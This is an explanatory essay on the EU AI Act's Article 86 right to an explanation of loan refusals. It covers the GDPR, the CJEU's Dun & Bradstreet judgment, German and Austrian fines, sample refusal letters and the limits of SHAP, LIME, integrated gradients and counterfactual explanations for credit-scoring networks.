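
Lawyers disagreed about the value of Article 86 even before the AI Act became law. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argued in April 2024 that the GDPR overshadowed the new right. The SCHUFA judgment had widened Article 22 of the GDPR, and an Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had read Article 15 as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. Article 86 gives way to those rights, so it adds less as they widen. AlgoSoc also suggested that people might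 find it easier to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions.

That suggestion is hard to accept for a loan of a few thousand euros, because few people would go to court over such a sum and technical documentation describes the system rather than how it handled one application. AlgoSoc itself acknowledged that a person can use Article 86 without starting legal proceedings.

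The main argument for Article 86 is that it covers decisions in which a human takes part. AlgoSoc gives the example of public bodies that use software to pick out people suspected of fraud, whom officials then investigate. The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 22(1), will usually not cover this, but Article 86 can. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) also concludes that Article 86(1) is broader than Article 22(1) and can apply to almost every partly or fully automated decision made with a high-risk system.

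AlgoSoc also mentions decisions based on anonymous data, such as anonymised GPS records, which the GDPR does not cover. This matters little to a loan applicant, because a lender needs data about her to assess her.

Both arguments compare Article 86 only with the GDPR. Article 86 adds little for consumer loans because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers decisions with a human involved, and covering those decisions was the best reason for having Article 86. It might still require the lender to disclose a main element of the decision that was not part of the creditworthiness assessment, such as a policy of not lending for a particular purpose. It could also help a mortgage applicant if a loan officer used an AI recommendation to decide their case.

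Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive still needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. Without the GDPR, for example, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the credit agency. Article 86 matters more outside lending. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading an AI ranking, the applicant cannot use consumer credit law, and the GDPR's rule may not cover her either because the recruiter was involved in the decision.

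### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It also said that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so the applicant could no longer have objected that a clerk could have assessed her. She would still have been entitled to information about the logic behind the decision, so the change mainly threatened her chance of avoiding an automated one.

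The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have disliked the idea. The digital rights network EDRi found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 remains in force, along with the CJEU's reading of it in the SCHUFA case.

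## What must an explanation of a loan refusal say?

None of the three laws lists what a lender has to write to a refused applicant. The most detailed guidance on what makes an explanation meaningful comes from the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about a refused phone contract.

### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a new or extended contract to a customer, identified in court as CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the result. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret covered everything it had not already told her.

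The agency had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not explain how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling was final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

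CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out what exactly the agency owed her. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different answers receive the same value, as when a scorecard gives equal points for any job held between one and five years.

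The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The information the agency had sent CK, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good. But the operator had relied on an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue, and it asked the CJEU whether people have a right to verify what companies tell them. Without that right, it reasoned, any company could give out false information.

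### What the judges required

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The judges reasoned that a person can't properly contest an automated decision, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows, without understanding the reasons for it.

Under paragraphs 58 to 62 of the judgment, the company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so a clear account of a different calculation is not enough. If CK's refusal rested on a different profile from the one she had seen, the agency had to explain the difference between them.

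The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, a point on which the judges disagreed with the expert. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement. A lender that uses a neural network therefore cannot just send the applicant the network's weights. Nor can it refuse to explain because the network is too complicated, since under paragraph 61 complexity does not release a company from its duty. This is hard on such lenders, but the opposite rule would have rewarded companies for choosing the most complicated model available.

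Paragraph 62 of the judgment in CK's case seems to give companies an easier way to comply. The judges wrote that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if the company says how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that she would have been approved if she had been in her job for a year. Companies will like this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, because it reveals little about the model.

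One such sentence is not always enough. The judges wrote only that a court "could" accept it as transparent and intelligible. They still required the company to explain what it actually did, and a counterfactual can be correct while leaving most of that out. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with either a year in her job or a different postcode. If the lender mentions only the job, its explanation is true, but she won't learn from it that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

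CK can check whether the data about her are correct, because the GDPR gives everyone access to their own data. But the judges did not give her an automatic right to the list of other scores, or any other means of testing the agency's account herself. She depends on a data protection authority or a court to do that.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a company's trade secret. In paragraphs 74 to 76 the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, because it requires weighing the interests in each case. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

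So a lender can't refuse to explain its decision just by saying that its scoring method is confidential. In practice, the applicant may still have to complain or sue before anyone independent looks at the information. The judgment also leaves open when the lender has to submit it.

The conflict between explaining a refusal and keeping the scoring formula secret is smaller than it first appears. Competitors would most like to have the formula, but the judges considered it the least useful information for the applicant. Telling her which of her data the company used, and how they affected the decision, reveals much less to competitors. Companies have some reason to worry, because someone who collected enough letters with exact point values could reconstruct the scorecard. Rounding the numbers would reduce that risk, so it doesn't justify withholding the reasons.

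### From the GDPR to Article 86

The ruling is about the GDPR, and it binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Article 86 is worded differently and belongs to a different law, so a court applying it could take guidance from the ruling but would not have to follow it.

BEUC argues that courts should interpret Article 86 in line with the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on the GDPR. The judges described the GDPR right as a right to an explanation, which is what Article 86 provides, and both laws use the word "meaningful". BEUC also points out that the judges worked out the content of the right from the purpose of the law and from fundamental rights, and that a court can do the same with the AI Act. This last argument is the strongest, but the purpose the judges relied on was the right to contest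 an automated decision, which the AI Act does not contain. A court could instead rely on Recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which would include complaining to an authority or suing for discrimination. The court would probably reach a similar result to *Dun & Bradstreet* by slightly different reasoning.

For consumer loans, the ruling is also relevant to interpreting the Consumer Credit Directive. Like the GDPR, the directive refers to the logic and significance of the processing, and Górski considers the similar wording an important guide to what the directive requires.

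National courts have already started asking about Article 86. In November 2024 a court in Sofia sent the CJEU 17 questions about a telecoms company's claim against a customer who had not paid his bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer argues that Article 86 covers the company's automatic calculation of fees. In another case, listed by EU Law Radar, a court asks whether an expert's verification of an AI system's result satisfies the right to an explanation. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) concluded that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. An expert's verification should not satisfy the right, because telling a loan applicant that a specialist has checked her score does not tell her why she was refused.

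### The system's role and the decision's main elements

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, 2025), the Austrian ministry's manual for businesses, describes how a lender could explain the system's role. The lender should describe what the system did, such as evaluating or pre-sorting applications. It should say whether an employee could correct the output, and whether they did. It should also state how much the system contributed; "low", "medium" or "high" would be enough.

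That scale is too coarse to explain a loan refusal. An applicant who reads that the score influenced the decision "to a high degree" still can't tell whether anyone with her score ever gets a loan. The lender knows its own practice and can tell her, for example, that it refuses everyone with fewer than 85 points, or that its loan officers approve about three in ten such applicants.

The lender must also explain the main elements "of the decision taken". The lender makes that decision, not the system, so the explanation has to include reasons from outside the model, such as a minimum income or a loan officer's doubts about a payslip. The Research Institute's list includes the main criteria, their weight, the data about the applicant and any preliminary decisions, such as placing her in a risk group.

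A lender could argue that it need not list the data it used, because the legislators dropped that requirement from the European Parliament's draft. But an applicant can hardly understand the main elements of a decision without knowing which facts about her it was based on.

The word "main" allows the lender to leave out minor factors, though nobody has said how minor they must be. A sensible minimum would be to list every factor that could have changed the result by itself, which could still be a long list for a model with 50 inputs.

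### Four tests

From the judgment and the text of Article 86 one can derive four tests for any explanation of the refusal.

| Test | What it requires | Basis in the judgment | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The reasons given are the ones that led to the refusal | "Actually applied", paragraph 58 | "Decision taken", Article 86 |
| Specific | The explanation deals with this applicant's data and result | Paragraphs 57 and 61 | "Decision taken", Article 86 |
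| Intelligible | She can understand it without technical or legal training | Paragraphs 58 and 59 | "Clear", Article 86 |
| Usable | She can use it to find mistakes, recognise unlawful reasons and contest the refusal | Paragraphs 55 and 56 | "Meaningful", Article 86, and Recital 171 |

An explanation can pass some of these and fail the rest. For example, "Lenders prefer people with stable jobs" is intelligible but not specific to her.

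Faithfulness and intelligibility are the hardest requirements to reconcile, because any short account of a large network leaves something out. The judges ruled that a company need not describe every step, but they did not let it replace the real reasons with more convenient ones. So an explanation can be faithful without being complete, as long as the missing parts would not change the applicant's understanding of why she was refused.

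The applicant can judge whether a letter is specific, intelligible and usable, but she usually can't tell whether it is faithful, because checking that requires comparing it with what the system did.

### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the lender's system works like the scorecard described earlier, on which she got 80 points and needed 85, and that a loan officer can make exceptions. The lender might send her this:

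> We assessed your application with the help of a modern AI system. The system considers many factors, including income, existing debts and employment. Unfortunately, you did not meet our lending criteria. The details of our scoring are a trade secret. We would be pleased to hear from you again.

Every sentence is intelligible and may be true, but none is specific or usable. The lender could send the same letter to everyone it refuses. The applicant doesn't learn whether a person was involved, whether the lender has her income right, or what would have to change before she applies again. The sentence about trade secrets lets the lender decide for itself what it may keep secret, which the CJEU has ruled out under the GDPR.

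The next letter would pass. All of its sentences are intelligible, so the right-hand column shows only the other tests.

| Sentence in the letter | Tests it meets |
|---|---|
| Our automated scoring system gave you 80 points, and we normally refuse applications with fewer than 85. | Faithful, specific |
| A loan officer, who can make exceptions, read your payslips and bank statements and found no reason to make one. | Faithful, specific |
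| The system used four facts: your income of €2,100 a month, debt payments that take up 30% of it, eight months in your job, and no missed payments in the last two years. | Faithful, specific, usable |
| You missed 50 of the available points, 20 of them because of your short time in the job. | Faithful, specific, usable |
| We count this because past customers in their first year in a job repaid their loans less often. | Faithful, usable |
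| With a year in the job you would have 90 points and would pass, provided that your other answers and our scoring rules stay the same. | Faithful, specific, usable |
| If we have a fact wrong or have overlooked something, write to the address below, and an employee who did not handle your application will review it. | Usable |

The first two sentences explain the system's role, and the next three explain the main elements of the decision. The table marks six sentences as faithful only on the assumption that the lender's records confirm them. A lender that uses a scorecard can check this in a minute.

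A lender using a neural network could send the same letter, and the applicant would notice no difference. But the network has no column of points showing that her short time in the job lowered her score by 20. The lender would have to get that figure another way, and if it is wrong, this letter does her more harm than the vague one because she will base her plans on it.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

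German data protection authorities have fined companies for answers much like the vague letter. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 that had automatically rejected a customer's credit card application. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and notes that the customer had a good credit history and a high income. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp: "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision."

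Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) later imposed a larger fine. According to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a financial company had to pay €492,000 after its software turned down several credit card applicants with good credit ratings and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which would have been considerably higher if it had not cooperated and improved its procedures.

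According to the HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the company's replies were so general that customers could not understand the decisions. The authority expects a company to tell people, on request, which factors were decisive in their own case. It worked with the company on new wording that makes refusals understandable while protecting legitimate secrets. This suggests that trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies often claim.

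The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ruled on a complaint that noyb brought for a customer against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The supplier had automatically rejected the customer because of the agency's assessment. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority found the fully automated scoring unlawful, restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose information.

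These decisions rest on the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, not on Article 86. In both German cases the companies had said too little, which a regulator can see by reading the letter. Wrong reasons in a detailed letter are much harder to detect. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency had sent her a good score that conflicted with the refusal.

### Competing ideas of a good explanation

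BEUC wants the explanation to help consumers detect breaches of the law. An applicant should be able to tell from it whether the lender failed to notify her that it was using a high-risk system, whether human oversight was missing, and whether the system relied on biased or poorly validated data. She could then use the explanation to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants lenders to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A lender that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed time.

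The reasoned refusal is a good idea, especially since the scope of Article 86 is so uncertain. But the letter is unlikely to expose the lender's own failings. A lender won't admit that its oversight was inadequate, and bias in the training data shows up only across thousands of applications. Regulators who can inspect the system are better placed to find such problems. Guidelines also couldn't oblige lenders to explain every refusal without being asked, because Article 86 only gives people a right to obtain an explanation. BEUC accepts that legislation may be needed if guidelines aren't enough.

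The Research Institute's manual is more useful to an employee who has to answer a request. It recommends answering free of charge and within a month, as under the GDPR, and includes a template that uses a rejected loan application as its example. The template has fields for the system's role, the data, the criteria and their weighting, and the effects on the person. The Institute recommends adding who reviewed the output and where to complain. A companion manual covers what consumers can ask for.

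A lender that filled in every field carefully would produce a decent letter. But the template has no field for what would have changed the result, the one kind of information the CJEU suggested might be enough. It also doesn't prompt the employee to check whether the stated weights accurately describe the model. An employee in a hurry could fill it in with phrases from the vague letter above.

People can draw false conclusions from a correct explanation, a problem the template doesn't address. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would get a loan with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that being two years older won't matter and that having more than $14,000 would be at least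 as good. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false.

Their remedy is a card that sets out the limits of the advice. In a sample card, based on a simple model trained on German loan data, the bank tells an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans do not affect the advice, but a new job or more dependants might. The specimen letter sets cruder limits, since its advice holds only if her other answers and the scoring rules stay the same.

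Explanation Cards make an explanation more usable and can also reveal oddities. An applicant who reads that opening a checking account could lose her the loan has something to contest. But nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings; Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Because the card covers only the model, they suggest that a lender could use it as a starting point for an Article 86 explanation, but would have to add what the loan officer did.

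Górski thinks that all such technical explanations fail because they don't justify the refusal. People expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not with an account of what happened in her brain. If she relies on an expert, she can't justify the ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski wants lenders to meet the same standard, which he calls "justifiable AI". Under this standard, a lender may keep the model's inner workings to itself, but it must give a justification that the applicant can understand and challenge.

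He is right that a causal account is not enough. If the applicant learns that her eight months in the job lowered her score by 20 points, she may fairly ask why that should count. The Consumer Credit Directive requires the assessment to use relevant information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, so the lender should have an answer. The sentence about past customers in the specimen letter is meant to provide one. She can reply that her case is different, perhaps because she has worked in the same profession for ten years.

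The comparison with judges fails because a judge's reasons serve a different purpose from a lender's. A judge's reasons have to support the ruling in law, and a higher court can overturn it if they don't, whatever the judge was thinking. A lender is mostly free to refuse, so it can nearly always find a respectable reason in an application. A short time in the job would justify refusing thousands of people, including a woman whose score the model lowered because of her postcode. That justification would not help her, and it would fail the CJEU's requirement to explain what the company actually did. The lender can justify the reason its model used only if it knows what that reason was.

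## Can post-hoc methods explain one decision of a neural network?

A neural network doesn't show how many points each input contributed to an applicant's score, so a lender that uses one has to get the reasons for its decision from a post-hoc method. Feature attribution assigns each input a positive or negative share of the score. A counterfactual search looks for changes to the inputs that would have led to approval. Both suit a network with a fixed list of inputs, such as income, debts and payment history, because the lender can change one input and see how the score changes.

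In the next example, the applicant is worse off than before. Her debt payments take up 45% of her income, and she missed a payment two months ago. The network scores her 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.65.

### Dividing the blame with SHAP

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the model's inputs as the players and its score as the payout.

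The lender first picks a reference applicant to compare her with. Suppose it picks someone typical of all applicants, whose debt payments take up 30% of income and who last missed a payment four years ago. The two are otherwise alike. The network gives the reference applicant a score of 0.80. The lender then swaps in our applicant's figures. The score falls to 0.70 with her debt alone, 0.72 with her missed payment alone, and 0.50 with both.

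How much her debt lowers the score depends on the order of the swaps. Swapping in her debt first lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70, a loss of 0.10. Swapping it in after the missed payment lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.50, a loss of 0.22. SHAP averages the two losses, so debt gets −0.16. The missed payment gets −0.14, the average of −0.08 and −0.20. Together they account for the whole 0.30 gap between her score and the reference applicant's.

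For *n* inputs, the SHAP value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The software usually averages this score over many reference applicants. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. A network with fifty inputs has more than a quadrillion possible sets, so the software estimates the Shapley values from a sample.

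Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of splitting a score into a sum that has three properties. The values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. An absent input gets a value of zero. If the network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its value does not fall. These are sensible rules for dividing a score among inputs, but they do not guarantee that the applicant can use the values to answer their questions.

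The network would give her 0.70 with the reference applicant's payment record, or 0.72 with the reference applicant's debt, so either change alone would get her the loan. But if the lender tells her that debt lowered her score by 0.16 and the missed payment by 0.14, she will probably add the figures back. She would then expect 0.64 without the missed payment, just short of the 0.65 threshold, and might decide that there is no point in disputing it. Together, the two problems lower her score by 0.12 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP attributes half of that 0.12 to each problem, and its calculation does not use the threshold.

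The result also depends on the reference. The lender could just as reasonably compare her with a typical approved applicant, whose debt payments take up 20% of income and who has never missed a payment.

| | Compared with a typical applicant | Compared with a typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score with her debt alone | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Score with her missed payment alone | 0.72 | 0.74 |
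| Score with both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP value of her debt | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| SHAP value of her missed payment | −0.14 | −0.26 |

Now the missed payment is by far the main reason, though neither the network nor the applicant has changed. Both columns are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these along with the results. A lender could follow this advice by adding the words "compared with a typical approved applicant", which the applicant needs to understand the figures.

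The lender also has to decide how to fill in inputs that depend on each other. If it simply mixes her values with someone else's, it may ask the network to score a 22-year-old who has been in the same job for 20 years. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this by using the expected score given only the known inputs, although they then simplify the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent. Without that assumption, the method can give a large share to an input that the network does not use. If people in her postcode tend to have low incomes, learning her postcode lowers the expected score even when the network does not use postcodes. An applicant who suspects discrimination could then get a letter that mistakenly confirms it.

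### LIME and gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the network in the neighbourhood of one applicant. It works in four steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of her application, with somewhat different debts, income and so on.
2. The network scores each copy.
3. The software gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles her real application.
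4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores, usually a sum of a few inputs multiplied by coefficients, and those coefficients are the explanation.

LIME picks the formula *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *L* measures the mismatch between *g* and the network *f* on the copies, weighted by π, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful formula if the network's output bends sharply even close to her application. They suggest measuring the mismatch on the copies and reporting it, which a lender could do before it signs the letter.

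Gradient-based methods use the network's internal arithmetic to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Software can calculate the gradient quickly and exactly, but it can miss an obvious reason. Suppose another network lowers the score as debt rises to 40% of income, but does not lower it further beyond that point. For an applicant at 45%, the gradient for debt is zero, even though her debt has lowered her score by the maximum amount.

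Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference applicant *x*′ to the real one *x*. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input *i* the value

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. The sum includes the stretch where debt still mattered, so debt gets its share. As with SHAP, the values add up to the gap between the two scores. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

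Integrated gradients can divide the credit differently from SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the reference, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to be explained, so the score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the reference to the case. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the score without the other. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers.

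### When the methods disagree

Practitioners often encounter such disagreements. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal according to one method and a reason against it according to another.

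Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on several kinds of model. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants than on an American criminal justice dataset, possibly because the loan data had 20 inputs instead of seven, so there were more ways to rank them. The disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

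The best defence of these methods is that they measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong. LIME describes how the score responds to changes near the applicant, while SHAP accounts for the gap between her score and somebody else's. Sarpong and Commey take this view, and it is correct, but it does little to help an applicant whose letter doesn't mention which of these the lender measured. A lender could run all six methods and report the one with the least embarrassing reasons, and the applicant could not tell from the letter.

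*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach, training the network so that post-hoc methods agree more. This spares the lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement does not show that the reason given is the true one, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs can explain the same refusal differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of explanations for credit risk, also traces LIME's instability to it. Using more copies reduces the problem. A lender can also make the software reuse the same random numbers, which makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

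SHAP looks more stable than LIME on older kinds of model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found this was generally true for random forests and support vector machines. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME noisier than SHAP on models built from decision trees, including models trained on the German credit data.

The advantage disappears on an actual neural network. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested a network on several datasets, including bank and home-equity credit data, where LIME and SHAP both scored below the threshold for high instability. On a third dataset, SHAP's average robustness was 13.5%, LIME's 17.8%, and DeepLIFT's 85.0%. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output for a reference case and passes the differences back through the layers. A lender that wants stable attributions for a network might therefore do better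 with a method made for networks than with one that works on any model.

SHAP's exact arithmetic can hide this instability. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the values added up to the right total in all 3,240 explanations, with an error of at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. SHAP values do this by construction, so a correct total is not evidence that an explanation is stable. It is more useful to repeat the calculation with different samples and slightly different inputs, and to leave out of the letter any reason that appears in only some of the results.

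### Explanations that hide the real reason

A dishonest lender could design a model to mislead these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, including one for the German credit data, and got both methods to produce innocent-looking explanations for them. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

Researchers have proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). Supervision is a better safeguard, because supervisors can inspect the system and its past decisions and so do not have to rely on the explanations. The applicant does have to rely on them, so she can trust an explanation only as much as she can trust the supervision behind it.

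Few lenders are likely to build a model to deceive the authorities, since doing so takes skill and leaves evidence. A lender that would rather cite debt than the missed payment can much more easily pick a reference applicant against which debt ranks first, as it did against the typical applicant in the table, and still defend every number. Supervisors could prevent this by requiring lenders to choose one reference in advance and use it for everyone.

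### What an honest attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even an honest, correctly calculated attribution can be useless for working out what would happen if one of the applicant's inputs changed.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. Linear is used here in a specific sense: when the model is a sum of separate effects, the method's value for each input depends on that input's effect alone. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously, that the reference includes values some distance from the applicant's, and that the model can represent nonlinear relationships, as almost any neural network can.

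Take any attribution for debt, say −0.16. Under these conditions there is a network in which slightly more debt would raise the applicant's score, another in which it would lower it, and both give debt exactly −0.16. The proof constructs such networks by leaving the score near the applicant as it is and altering it far away, where the reference applicants are. The attribution changes and the behaviour that matters to her does not. Any test that tries to tell the two networks apart from the attribution alone therefore satisfies

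specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one kind of network, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the other. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no test based on the attribution can guarantee better results.

The toy network from the beginning shows the effect. Its risk score is 2 max(0, *d* − *t*) − max(0, *d* + *t* − 1), where *d* is debt, *t* is time in the job and a higher score is worse. Compare a person with *d* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.9, whose risk is −0.5, with someone who has no debt and has only just started work, whose risk is 0. Adding her debt raises the risk from 0 to 1.2 if time in the job is 0, but lowers it from 0 to −0.5 if time in the job is 0.9. The SHAP value of her debt is the average of these two changes, +0.35, so her debt appears to have made her riskier. But her risk would rise if she paid off some of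 the debt, and would be 0 if she paid off all of it, so anyone who used the SHAP value as advice would tell her to do the wrong thing.

A worst-case theorem may not describe networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions could predict if raising an input would raise or lower the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data like a lender's, but they also failed in many cases.

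SHAP correctly accounts for the gap between two scores, so it supports a statement such as "compared with a typical applicant, your debt accounts for 0.16 of the difference". People also use such statements to decide what to change. An applicant who reads that debt was the main reason will try to reduce her debt, but SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of doing so.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this problem. One is to use a linear model, for which all the methods give the right answer. The other is to skip attribution and run the network again with different inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model with ten inputs is sensitive to a 5% change in them, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the model's output never changes faster than its inputs. For the credit network with 15,301 weights and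 constants, that many runs take about 300 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, so no lender could test every combination of 50 inputs, but it can easily test each input alone or all 1,225 pairs.

### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual search runs the network again in a systematic way. It looks for the application *x*′ most similar to the real application *x* that the lender would have approved:

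minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ 0.65,

where *f* is the network's score and *d* measures how different the two applications are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a calculation that standard training software can do. The software keeps the network's weights fixed, adjusts the inputs instead, and minimises

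λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the desired score. It gradually increases λ, which makes missing that score more costly, until *x*′ is close enough to it.

To compare a change in debt with a change in payment history, the method divides each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants, specifically the median distance from the median, and adds up the results. This measure also favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain.

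Suppose the applicant would reach 0.65 if her debt payments took up 35% of her income instead of 45%. If debt shares typically vary by ten percentage points, this change has a distance of 1. She would also reach 0.65 if she had missed the payment 38 months ago instead of two. If the time since a missed payment typically varies by 12 months, that change has a distance of 3. The search returns the change in debt because its distance is smaller, and the lender writes: "We would have approved you if your debt payments had taken up 35% of your income."

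The lender can confirm that this sentence is true by running the network once. The sentence also avoids the problems with SHAP, since it takes the threshold into account and makes no claim about how much each factor contributed. But it leaves out the missed payment. If the credit agency recorded that payment by mistake, she could have the entry deleted, and the table shows that the network would then give her 0.86. Without knowing this, she may spend two years paying off debts instead.

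There are usually many valid counterfactuals, and the choice of distance determines which one ranks first, much as the choice of reference determines the main reason in SHAP. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several different ones, but a network with 50 inputs may have hundreds, so there has to be a rule for choosing among them. The same minimum would work here as for the decision's main elements, which is to give every input that could have reversed the refusal on its own, and pairs only if no single input could have.

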